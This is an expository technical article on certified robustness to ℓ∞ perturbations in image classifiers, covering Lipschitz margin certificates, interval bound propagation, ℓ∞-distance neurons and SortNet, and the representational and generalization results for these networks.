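# ℓ∞-distance networks, SortNet and other networks that are Lipschitz by construction under ℓ∞

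## Certified robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations and the Lipschitz constant

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score (also called a logit) for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Neural networks make accurate classifiers, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can often give a wrong class the highest score. The altered image is then called an adversarial example. Research on certified robustness seeks classifiers and proof methods that guarantee no change up to a stated size can produce an adversarial example.

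The size of a perturbation is usually measured by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value among its entries. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε changes each input coordinate by at most ε. All coordinates may change at once, so the allowed inputs fill a cube of side 2ε around the original image, with one dimension per pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets every colour value shift by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

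Most work on proving robustness keeps the ordinary network and bounds its outputs over that cube. A smaller line of work changes the network so that no score can change by more than the largest change in any input. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) built such networks from units that compute an ℓ∞ distance. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) generalised them to SortNet, whose units take weighted sums of sorted values.

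### Accuracy measures and test settings

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation of radius ε. For an ordinary network, robust accuracy is usually infeasible to compute because finding the exact radius at which a prediction first changes is NP-hard. Researchers therefore compute lower and upper bounds on it.

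The upper bound comes from an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a point in the cube, takes a small step in a direction that increases the network's loss, moves any coordinate that has left the cube back to its face, and repeats. PGD accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after this attack. It is only an upper bound because the attack can miss a perturbation that causes an error. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight and a small network at ε = 0.1. The network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation that PGD found with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. Exhaustive search found another perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a two.

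Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions are proven to hold under every perturbation of radius up to ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and PGD accuracy is an upper bound. One network that Gowal and colleagues trained for robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 98.94% clean accuracy and, at ε = 0.1, 97.89% PGD accuracy and 97.77% certified accuracy, so robustness is undecided for only 12 of the 10,000 test images. An ordinarily trained network in the same comparison has a higher clean accuracy, 99.35%, but its PGD accuracy is 72.28% at ε = 0.1 and 0.43% at ε = 0.2.

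Certified accuracy depends on the method of proof as well as on the network. For example, one CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 44.12% at ε = 2/255 with a fast bounding method and 50.02% with a slow solver. Comparisons between papers therefore have to account for the method of proof.

The literature has settled on a handful of test settings.

| Test set | Content | Input values | Classes | Usual radii ε |
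|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | greyscale handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 3,072 | 10 | 2/255, 8/255 and, less often, 16/255 |
| TinyImageNet | larger colour photographs | 12,288 | 200 | 1/255 |

The standard test radii have hardly changed in years. Gowal and colleagues already used both MNIST radii and the two smaller CIFAR-10 radii in 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still test on MNIST at 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet at 1/255. Networks can be certified at much larger radii on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white.

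At these radii, the cubes around images of different classes do not overlap. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces earlier measurements of half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels, which is 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10. The first is a little above the MNIST radius of 0.3, and the second is more than three times the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). A classifier that is perfectly robust on these images therefore exists. It is difficult to learn one that also works on new images, and to prove that it is robust. The best network of 2018 in the comparison by Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

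### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

A function f is L-Lipschitz with respect to a norm if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L for which this holds is the function's Lipschitz constant. It caps how fast the output can change, and it depends on the norm. For f(x) = x₁ + x₂, changing each coordinate by up to ε can change the output by up to 2ε, so the constant under ℓ∞ is 2. Under the Euclidean norm ℓ2 it is √2, and under ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes, it is 1. The ℓ∞ constant of a weighted sum is the sum of its absolute weights. This is one reason ℓ∞ is an awkward norm for images. A weighted sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can have constant 1 under ℓ2 and about 55 under ℓ∞.

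For a network with several output scores, being 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ means that no score moves by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. A robustness proof follows almost at once. Let y be the correct class and g₁(x), g₂(x), … the scores, and define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the largest score of any other class:

margin(x) = g_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of g_j(x).

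Now perturb x by some δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The correct class's score can fall by at most ε, so g_y(x + δ) ≥ g_y(x) − ε. Any rival's score can rise by at most ε, so g_j(x + δ) ≤ g_j(x) + ε. Subtracting the second from the first gives

g_y(x + δ) − g_j(x + δ) ≥ margin(x) − 2ε.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ε < margin(x)/2, so the correct class keeps the highest score under every perturbation smaller than half the margin. For example, if the correct class scores 0.50 and the next highest class scores 0.42, the margin is 0.08 and the prediction is certified for any radius below 0.04. That covers 8/255 (0.031) but not 16/255 (0.063). Computing the margin takes one forward pass and a subtraction. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs whose margin exceeds 2ε.

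If the constant is L instead of 1, the guaranteed radius becomes margin/(2L). Multiplying all scores by ten therefore leaves the radius unchanged, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten. The factor of 1/2 is specific to ℓ∞. Zhang and colleagues give the factor for any ℓp norm as 2^(1/p)/2, which is about 0.71 for ℓ2. The factor is larger for ℓ2 because, with L = 1, a perturbation of size ε moves the score vector by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, so the top score cannot fall by ε while a rival rises by ε.

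A large enough margin is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. For example, the scores g₁(x) = x₁ and g₂(x) = x₁ − 0.01 always differ by 0.01, so the first class wins for every input, but the certificate covers only radii below 0.005. The certificate uses the worst-case change in each score separately, even if those changes cannot occur together. How far the certified radius falls below the true one therefore depends on the network.

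Certification also requires a reliable value for L. The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network made entirely of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. For ordinary layers, this product is usually far too large to be useful. Limiting the sum of absolute weights in each row of every layer to 1 brings the product down to 1, but severely restricts what the network can represent. The ℓ∞-distance neuron avoids this constraint because it is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ for any weights. It outputs the largest absolute difference between the corresponding coordinates of its input and its weight vector, plus a bias.

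### Bounding an ordinary network layer by layer

The other approach leaves the network's units unchanged and tracks the set of values that the cube of allowed inputs can produce at each layer. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to handle, so interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces it after every layer with a box, defined by a lower and an upper bound for each unit.

An ordinary network alternates between affine layers, which compute z = Wx + b with weight matrix W and bias b, and activations such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For an affine layer, IBP stores each interval as a centre and a radius. It applies the layer to the centres and multiplies the radii by |W|, the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

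Take an input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Let the affine layer have two units,

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1.

Their centres are 1.0 and 0.1, and both have radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The intervals are therefore [0.8, 1.2] for a₁ and [−0.1, 0.3] for a₂. After the ReLU they are [0.8, 1.2] and [0, 0.3]. Taken separately, these intervals are still tight, because each output can reach both ends of its interval.

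IBP's bounds become loose one layer later. Suppose the correct class's score is the first output minus the second, and a single rival class has a fixed score of 0.6. IBP puts the correct score between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. Since 0.5 is below 0.6, IBP cannot certify the prediction. But the score can't drop to 0.5, because the first output reaches its minimum only at x₁ = 0.5 and the second reaches its maximum only at x₁ = 0.7. The true range is 0.7 to 1.1, so the prediction is robust. Multiplying Lipschitz constants gives a loose bound in the same way. Each of the two affine layers has constant 2 under ℓ∞, so their product is 4, while the true constant of the score is 2.

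IBP's bounds grow loose because a box holds no information about how the units depend on one another. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows this for networks of linear layers without activations. The exact radius of the output is |W_L ⋯ W₁| · ε, while IBP gives |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| · ε. IBP takes the absolute values of each matrix before multiplying, so positive and negative terms can't cancel as they do in the exact formula.

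The gap compounds with depth. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, calculate it for random orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect the input. With n units per layer, each layer multiplies the width of the IBP box by roughly √(2n/π). The best possible box around the final output is wider than the input cube by only one such factor, however many layers there are. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after three layers the IBP box is about 500 times as wide as the input cube, and the best box about 8 times. Mao and colleagues likewise find that, for linear networks at random initialisation, the ratio of exact to IBP width shrinks exponentially with depth.

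IBP is still useful because a network can be trained to make its interval bounds tighter. Gowal and colleagues used the bounds to compute worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. They put these scores into the training loss while slowly raising ε from zero. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. By the end of training, the bounds were nearly exact at the larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of test images and the slow solver certified 32.04%.

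Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) lowers clean accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images and 1,000 classes, an IBP-trained network had a clean accuracy of 15.96% and a certified accuracy of 6.13% at ε = 1/255, while ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 51.16%. Mao and colleagues explain that IBP can be exact only if the signs of the weights line up so that little cancels, which severely restricts the functions a network can compute. Later methods relax this restriction by mixing interval bounds with losses from attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a certain dataset of three points, no conventional network can have all three certified by IBP at a radius of half the distance between the classes.

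Complete verifiers remove the looseness by exact search over cases, but their running time is exponential in the worst case (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Kaulen and colleagues stopped the search after 1,000 seconds per input, yet verifying the networks from one training method on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 still took 1,311 hours.

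Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, gives good probabilistic guarantees under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, however, the largest radius it can certify shrinks like 1/√d as the number d of input values grows, as *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved for a broad class of noise distributions. Adding more noise does not help for large images. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that the amount needed to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius eventually hides the content of the image.

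## The ℓ∞-distance neuron and how it certifies a prediction

A unit in an ordinary network computes σ(w·x + b), where σ is its activation function. An ℓ∞-distance neuron has the same parameters, a weight vector w with one entry per input and a bias b, but it subtracts the weights from the inputs:

u(x) = (max over i of |x_i − w_i|) + b.

The ℓ∞ distance between x and w is the largest absolute difference between their coordinates, and the weight vector w is a point in the same space as the input. Inputs on the surface of a cube centered at w are all the same distance from w, so they give the same output. For a neuron with two inputs, the graph of u is an upside-down pyramid with its tip at w. The neuron needs no separate activation function, because the absolute value and the maximum already make it nonlinear.

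For a neuron with weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), bias 0 and input (0.6, 0.4, 0.7), the absolute differences between inputs and weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so the output is the largest, 0.4. The second and third inputs have no effect on the output unless one of their differences becomes the largest, whereas in a dot product every input with a non-zero weight contributes. Because only one input and one weight matter at a time, the neuron's gradients are very sparse, which makes training difficult.

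Distances also differ from dot products in that a large value indicates that the input does not resemble the weights. In the paper that introduced the neuron, Zhang and colleagues therefore negate the last layer's outputs to obtain the class scores, so the network predicts the class whose output neuron has the smallest value. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues use the outputs directly as scores. Negating a score does not affect how much it can change, so the certificate is the same either way.

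### Why a network of any depth is 1-Lipschitz

If a perturbation δ changes each input coordinate by at most ε, no class score changes by more than ε. The proof has three steps.

1. **One neuron.** For every coordinate i, the triangle inequality gives |x_i + δ_i − w_i| ≤ |x_i − w_i| + ε. No difference grows by more than ε, so the largest one does not either, and u(x + δ) ≤ u(x) + ε. Swapping the roles of x and x + δ gives u(x) ≤ u(x + δ) + ε. The output therefore moves by at most ε in either direction.
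2. **One layer.** Every neuron in a layer takes the same input, so each of its outputs moves by at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm of the change in the whole output vector is the largest of these individual changes, which is again at most ε.
3. **Many layers.** The change in the first layer's output is itself an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius at most ε, so the first two steps apply to the second layer, then to the third, and so on up to the scores.

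The guarantee holds for any weights and biases, so training does not need to constrain them. It also holds for any width and depth. In terms of interval bounds, each unit's interval extends at most ε to either side of its unperturbed value, however many layers come before it.

We can extend the example above to a small network with two classes. The first layer contains the neuron with weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and a second neuron with weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.8), both with bias 0. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.7), their outputs are 0.4 and 0.1. The output neuron for class A has weights (0.2, 0.1), and the one for class B has weights (1.0, 0.3). The distances are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so the scores after negation are −0.2 and −0.6. The margin is 0.4, which certifies the prediction A against every perturbation smaller than 0.2.

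| Change to every input | First layer | Score of A | Score of B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40, 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| +0.05 | 0.45, 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.55 | 0.30 |
| +0.20 | 0.60, 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

Raising every input by 0.05 moves each unit and each score by exactly 0.05, the most the proof allows. Lowering every input by 0.05 also moves the first neuron's output by the full 0.05, to 0.35. Raising every input by 0.20 makes the two classes tie, so the certified radius of 0.2 is exact for this input.

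### Why ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances give no such guarantee

The proof relies on two facts. A neuron's output changes by no more than the size of the input change, and a layer's output changes by no more than the largest change in any one of its neurons. The second fact is specific to the ℓ∞ norm.

In a layer of 100 neurons that compute ℓ2 distances, each neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, again by the triangle inequality, but the layer as a whole may not be. For example, if all 100 weight vectors are zero, moving the input from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.36, 0.48) changes it by 0.1 in ℓ2 and raises every output from 0.5 to 0.6. The output vector then moves by √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, ten times as far as the input.

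This failure also occurs when the neurons differ. Far from all the weight vectors, the distances to them grow at almost the same rate in the same direction, so a layer of m neurons has a Lipschitz constant of √m over the whole input space, whatever its weights. That is about 72 for a typical layer of 5,120 neurons. The constants can multiply from layer to layer, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a network of ℓp-distance neurons with finite p is not 1-Lipschitz even under its own ℓp norm.

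When every change is measured in ℓ∞, a layer's Lipschitz constant is no larger than that of its neurons, but an ℓp-distance neuron with finite p is no longer 1-Lipschitz. If all d of its inputs move by ε, the distance can change by as much as d^(1/p) · ε, and Zhang and colleagues show that d^(1/p) is also the Lipschitz constant of a whole layer. This constant is d for ℓ1 and √d for ℓ2, and approaches 1 only as p goes to infinity. The three-input neuron above has an ℓ1 distance of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Moving each input 0.05 further from its weight raises the distance to 0.85, a change of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15.

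Networks built on other distances have different purposes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *AdderNet*, replaced the multiplications in a convolutional network with negative ℓ1 distances, because subtractions and additions take less computation. A filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in 128 channels saves 1,152 multiplications per output value, by the formula in *Secure and Efficient L^p-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications* (2025). A later paper on the same design, *Universal Adder Neural Networks* (2021), contrasts its aim of minimising energy use with the certified robustness that the ℓ∞ distance offers. Wang and colleagues had also considered ℓ1- and ℓ2-distance neurons in 2019, to make networks more nonlinear.

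AdderNet's outputs are never positive, so it applies batch normalization after each layer, which shifts every unit's values to mean zero and rescales them to a standard spread. This rescaling can amplify perturbations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AdderNet is not robust even to ℓ1 perturbations, and that removing batch normalization would not restore a guarantee because the ℓ1 layers are not 1-Lipschitz. Without a bias, ℓ∞-distance neurons have a similar problem because their outputs are never negative. Zhang and colleagues solve it by subtracting each unit's mean without rescaling. After training, the subtracted mean is a fixed number that acts as a bias, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

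### Copying, negating and taking maxima

An ℓ∞-distance neuron does not multiply or add across inputs, but it can still perform several basic operations exactly. Zhang and colleagues do this by making one or more weights so large that the corresponding differences always exceed the others, then using the bias to subtract the large number.

To copy the first of three inputs, set the weights to (−10, 0, 0) and the bias to −10. For the input (0.3, −0.5, 0.8), the differences are |0.3 + 10| = 10.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The maximum is 10.3, and adding the bias gives 0.3, the first input. If the first input rises to 0.35, the output becomes 0.35, and changes in the other two have no effect. The same input and bias give other operations with other weights:

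| Weights | Largest difference | Output | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 0, 0) | 10.3 | 0.3 | copy of x₁ |
| (10, 0, 0) | 9.7 | −0.3 | −x₁ |
| (−10, −10, 0) | 10.3 | 0.3 | max(x₁, x₂) |
| (10, −10, 0) | 9.7 | −0.3 | max(−x₁, x₂) |
| (−10, −10, −10) | 10.8 | 0.8 | maximum of all inputs |
| (10, 10, 10) | 10.5 | 0.5 | −(minimum of all inputs) |

These operations are exact only while the inputs stay within a known range. With weights of size 10, they are exact if every input lies between −5 and 5, because the differences for the large weights are then at least 5 and the others at most 5. Pixel values between 0 and 1 are well within this range. Every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so bounded pixels also keep the later layers' values bounded, and a large enough weight size always exists.

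In an ordinary network, a weight of 10 can amplify a perturbation tenfold. An ℓ∞-distance neuron subtracts its weights from its inputs instead of multiplying by them, so a large weight does not amplify a perturbation. The neuron also cannot double an input or add two inputs, since both functions have Lipschitz constant 2 under ℓ∞ and the neuron's is at most 1.

The copy operation lets a deeper network represent everything a shallower one can, as long as the extra layers are wide enough to copy all the values they receive. Zhang and colleagues also use near-copies as the starting point for training deep networks. The maximum matters more for certified robustness, because a standard Lipschitz network cannot even approximate it over all inputs between 0 and 1.

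### Earlier neurons based on maxima

Neurons that add weights to their inputs and take a maximum are older than the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Ritter and Sussner defined the morphological perceptron, according to *Reduced Dilation-Erosion Perceptron for Binary Classification* (2020). The name comes from mathematical morphology, a branch of image processing that analyses shapes with maxima and minima. In the version in *Max-plus Operators Applied to Filter Selection and Model Pruning in Neural Networks* (2019), the neuron computes

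a(x) = max{b, max over i of (x_i + w_i)}.

Such a neuron is also called a max-plus neuron, because it replaces the sum with a maximum and the product with an addition. A min-plus neuron takes the minimum of the shifted inputs instead. Both are nonlinear without an activation function, as *Advances in the training, pruning and enforcement of shape constraints* (2020) notes for this family.

Both kinds of neuron are 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ for any weights, again because each shifted input changes by at most ε, so their maximum and minimum do too. Since |x_i − w_i| is the larger of x_i − w_i and w_i − x_i, an ℓ∞ distance is the maximum of two max-plus terms, one applied to x and the other to −x. Conversely, an ℓ∞-distance neuron with large weights, as in the table above, computes max(x_i + m_i) for any shifts m_i when its inputs are bounded.

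The absolute value makes a difference when layers are stacked. A max-plus neuron's output never falls when an input rises, so it cannot negate an input. In addition, two max-plus layers in a row are equivalent to one, as *Training morphological neural networks with gradient descent* (2024) points out. If the first layer has shifts b_jk and the second has shifts a_ij, then

max over j of (a_ij + max over k of (b_jk + x_k)) = max over k of (c_ik + x_k), with c_ik = max over j of (a_ij + b_jk).

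A network gains nothing from further max-plus layers unless they are separated by something else, such as a min-plus layer, a linear layer or an activation function. *Sparse Hybrid Linear-Morphological Networks* (2025) defines a max-plus network as having an activation function after each layer. ℓ∞-distance layers do not have this limitation, because they can alternate between maxima and negated minima.

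Some morphological layers use rank filters, which output the k-th largest value instead of the maximum or minimum. SortNet later built on the same operation.

### The networks used in practice

The standard ℓ∞-distance nets are fully connected, so every neuron takes all outputs of the previous layer. Zhang and colleagues use 5 layers for MNIST and 6 for CIFAR-10. Each hidden layer has 5,120 neurons, and the last layer has 10, one per class. Their follow-up keeps these shapes so that any improvement comes from the training method, and they use them again for SortNet.

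The MNIST network uses 82.7 million subtractions to classify an image, and the CIFAR-10 network uses 121 million. Each weight is used in exactly one subtraction, so each network has about as many weights as subtractions.

ℓ∞-distance neurons also work in convolutional layers, which, unlike fully connected layers, use the information about which pixels are neighbours. Each neuron computes its distance over a small patch, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. The Lipschitz proof is unchanged, because it holds for a maximum over any subset of the inputs and for any weights, shared or not.

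Zhang and colleagues tested a convolutional ℓ∞-distance network on CIFAR-10 and described the results as preliminary. The network has five convolutional ℓ∞-distance layers with 3 × 3 patches and 128 to 256 channels, followed by a fully connected ℓ∞-distance layer with 512 neurons and a small ordinary network as classifier. At ε = 8/255 it reached a certified accuracy of 34.30% and needed 566 million operations per image. The fully connected network with the same kind of classifier reached 35.42% with 123 million operations. These results do not show whether convolution helps, because Zhang and colleagues reused the training settings of the fully connected networks unchanged. In the follow-up they still list better architectures for images as an open problem.

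## What ℓ∞-distance networks can represent

Every ℓ∞-distance net computes a function that is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞, but this does not guarantee that these nets can represent every such function. Standard Lipschitz networks, for example, cannot approximate even the maximum of several inputs, a simple function that is also 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. What ℓ∞-distance nets can represent therefore has to be proved separately.

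### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

In the paper that introduced the neuron, Zhang and colleagues proved that ℓ∞-distance nets can approximate any single-output function f that is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ on a bounded set of inputs. For inputs with d coordinates and any error η > 0, some net with at most d + 2 neurons per layer stays within η of f on the whole set.

The proof starts from a grid. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the grid points be η/2 apart along every axis. For each grid point z, define

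p_z(x) = f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞.

This function equals f at z and falls with slope 1 as x moves away, so with two inputs its graph is a pyramid. The approximation g(x) is the maximum of p_z(x) over all grid points z, which is the height of the highest pyramid at x.

No pyramid rises above f, because f is 1-Lipschitz and so f(x) ≥ f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞ = p_z(x). Therefore g(x) ≤ f(x) everywhere. The function g is also never more than η below f. Rounding every coordinate of x down to the grid gives a grid point z within η/2 of x. Both f and p_z equal f(z) at z, and between z and x, f rises by at most η/2 and p_z falls by at most η/2. So f(x) − p_z(x) ≤ η, and since g(x) is at least p_z(x), f(x) − g(x) ≤ η as well.

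For a case with one input, take f(x) = x/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and a grid with spacing 0.25. The pyramids are now tents. At x = 0.6 their heights are:

| Grid point z | f(z) | Distance from 0.6 | Height of the tent at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.600 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.35 | −0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.10 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.100 |

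The highest tent gives 0.225, and the true value is 0.3. The approximation is exact at the grid points and worst where neighbouring tents cross, at about 0.094 too low. The proof guarantees only an error of at most 0.5 for this spacing. A spacing of 0.125 needs nine tents instead of five and halves the worst error to about 0.047.

The proof follows the plan of an earlier one for ReLU networks of limited width, which adds up one function per grid cell, equal to 1 inside the cell and 0 outside. Such a sum would not be 1-Lipschitz, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a maximum of pyramid-shaped functions. A maximum of 1-Lipschitz functions is always 1-Lipschitz.

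The network computes this maximum with only d + 2 neurons per layer. In each layer, d neurons copy the input for later layers. Another neuron computes the distance to the current grid point z, which is the largest of the 2d terms x_j − z_j and z_j − x_j over all coordinates j, by taking in one term per layer. The last neuron stores the highest pyramid value so far. Once a distance is complete, the last neuron compares f(z) minus that distance with its stored value and keeps the larger, while the distance neuron starts on the next grid point. These steps use only the exact copies, negations and maxima described in the previous section. Each grid point takes about 2d layers, so the network for the five tents is 3 neurons wide and about ten layers deep.

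The drawback of the construction is the number of grid points it needs. For η = 0.1 the grid has 21 points along each axis and 21^d in total, which is 441 for two inputs, 9,261 for three, and about 10^1037 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The networks used in practice have 5,120 neurons per layer, more than the theorem requires (786 for MNIST and 3,074 for CIFAR-10), but their 5 or 6 layers are far too few for the construction.

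No construction can avoid this growth. On a grid of points spaced slightly more than 2η apart along every axis, a 1-Lipschitz function can be just above η at some points and just below −η at the rest, in any combination. A network within η of that function must have the same sign as it at every point. For η = 0.1 the grid has 5^d points, so the architecture must be able to produce every pattern of signs on them. Zhang and colleagues also show that an ℓ∞-distance net with L layers of width W can do this for at most about L²W⁴ points, ignoring logarithmic factors, so L·W² must grow at least as fast as 5^(d/2), or about 2.2^d.

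So the theorem rules out the kind of representational gap that standard Lipschitz networks have, but it doesn't show what networks of realistic size can represent.

### Certifying every point of a training set

A classifier needs large margins only at the inputs that matter, so it does not have to match a given function everywhere. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues asked how large an ℓ∞-distance net must be to certify every example in a given dataset.

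The answer depends on how far apart the classes are. A dataset is r-separated if any two examples with different labels are more than 2r apart in ℓ∞ distance. Otherwise no classifier can be robust at radius r on all the examples, because the cubes of radius r around two differently labelled examples would share a point. The first section gave r as 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10. Two MNIST images of different digits therefore differ by at least about 0.74 in some pixel, and two CIFAR-10 images of different classes by at least about 54 of the 255 steps.

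Zhang and colleagues proved that for any r-separated dataset of n examples, there is a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net with n hidden neurons that has 100% certified accuracy on the dataset at radius r. They gave its weights explicitly.

1. Hidden neuron i has the i-th training example as its weight vector and bias 0. It outputs the distance from the input to that example.
2. The output neuron for class j has weight C for every hidden neuron whose example belongs to class j, weight 0 for all the others, and bias −C. The constant C is four times the largest absolute value of any coordinate in the dataset.

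In the output neuron for class j, an example of class j at distance D contributes the difference |D − C| = C − D, and an example of any other class contributes D itself. Because C is so large, the largest difference always comes from the nearest example of class j. The bias then removes C, so the score of class j is minus the distance to that example. The network is therefore a nearest-neighbour classifier, predicting the class of the closest training example.

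A training example is at distance 0 from itself, so the score of its own class is 0. Every example of another class is more than 2r away, so the score of every other class is below −2r. The margin therefore exceeds 2r, which certifies the prediction at radius r.

For example, let the points −2 and 2 on a line belong to class A and 0 to class B, so that C = 8. The hidden neurons output |x + 2|, |x| and |x − 2|. The output neuron for A has weights (8, 0, 8), the one for B has weights (0, 8, 0), and both have bias −8.

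| Input x | Hidden layer | Score of A | Score of B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0 | −2 | A |
| 0 | 2, 0, 2 | −2 | 0 | B |
| 0.9 | 2.9, 0.9, 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 | B |
| 1 | 3, 1, 1 | −1 | −1 | tie |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0 | −2 | A |

All three training points have a margin of 2, so the network certifies them at every radius below 1. No classifier can do better, because the points are only 2 apart.

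The network is far smaller than the one for approximating functions, because its size grows with the number of examples and not exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues call the size close to practical. They also give a deeper, narrower version, in which each hidden layer holds two copies of the input, the K class scores found so far, and the distances to one batch of training examples. With L layers, it needs n/(L − 1) + K + 2d neurons per hidden layer. That is 16,154 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with six layers, and 16,578 for the 60,000 of MNIST with five, about three times the 5,120 in the networks they trained. At a width of 5,120, 18 layers would be enough for MNIST, but no depth is enough for CIFAR-10 because the two copies of the input already take 6,144 neurons.

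Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the global Lipschitz constant, which is 1 in their construction, is enough for certification. Earlier work had suggested that certification needs the local constant, the largest slope near the particular input, which is laborious to compute. Their conclusion is right for the training points, where the certificate is tight.

### From training images to new ones

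The nearest-neighbour network memorises its training set. The proof doesn't rely on images of the same class looking alike, so the construction would still certify every training image if the labels were shuffled at random, provided that all the images were far enough apart. The network gives a new image the label of the closest training image, but ℓ∞ distance is a weak guide to whether two photographs show the same kind of object, because it depends only on the one colour value where they differ most.

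The original paper does contain a result on new images, for two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and a network g with a single output whose sign is the prediction. Because g is 1-Lipschitz, the prediction holds at radius ε whenever y·g(x) > ε. The factor of 1/2 from the margin certificate disappears because there is only one score to move. The robust test error is the probability that a new example has some perturbation of radius ε that the network misclassifies. With high probability over the choice of n training examples, every ℓ∞-distance net with L layers of width W satisfies, for any extra margin s between 0 and 1,

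robust test error ≤ (share of training examples with y·g(x) ≤ ε + s) + Õ(L·W² / (s·√n)) + two small terms.

The symbol Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The first term is an error count on the training set, and it is small when the margin is large. The second term is the penalty for choosing the network from a large family.

The derivation has three steps.

1. By the Lipschitz property, the robust test error at radius ε is at most the share of new examples with y·g(x) ≤ ε. This replaces a question about all perturbations with one about unperturbed examples.
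2. A classical bound limits how much worse this share can be on new examples than on training examples. The gap is at most 48/s times the Rademacher complexity of the family, a measure of how well its members can fit random labels, plus the small terms.
3. The complexity is at most about √(V/n), where V is the largest number of points on which the family can produce every pattern of labels (its VC dimension). To bound V, Zhang and colleagues rewrite each ℓ∞-distance neuron as a small ReLU network. The whole network becomes a ReLU network of width about W² and depth about L·log W, and a known result for ReLU networks gives V = Õ(L²W⁴).

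The CIFAR-10 network has six layers of 5,120 neurons and was trained on 50,000 images, so L·W² is about 157 million and √n is about 224. The penalty is about 700,000, even with s = 1 and without the factor of 48. An error rate is never above 1, so the bound gives no information about this network's error rate. Bringing this term down to 1 would take about 2.5 × 10^16 training images.

A margin s that is realistic for CIFAR-10 multiplies the penalty by more than 13. Two images of different classes can be as close as about 0.212 in ℓ∞ distance, so a 1-Lipschitz function cannot give both a value of y·g(x) above 0.106. For all training images to have y·g(x) > ε + s at ε = 8/255, s must therefore stay below about 0.075.

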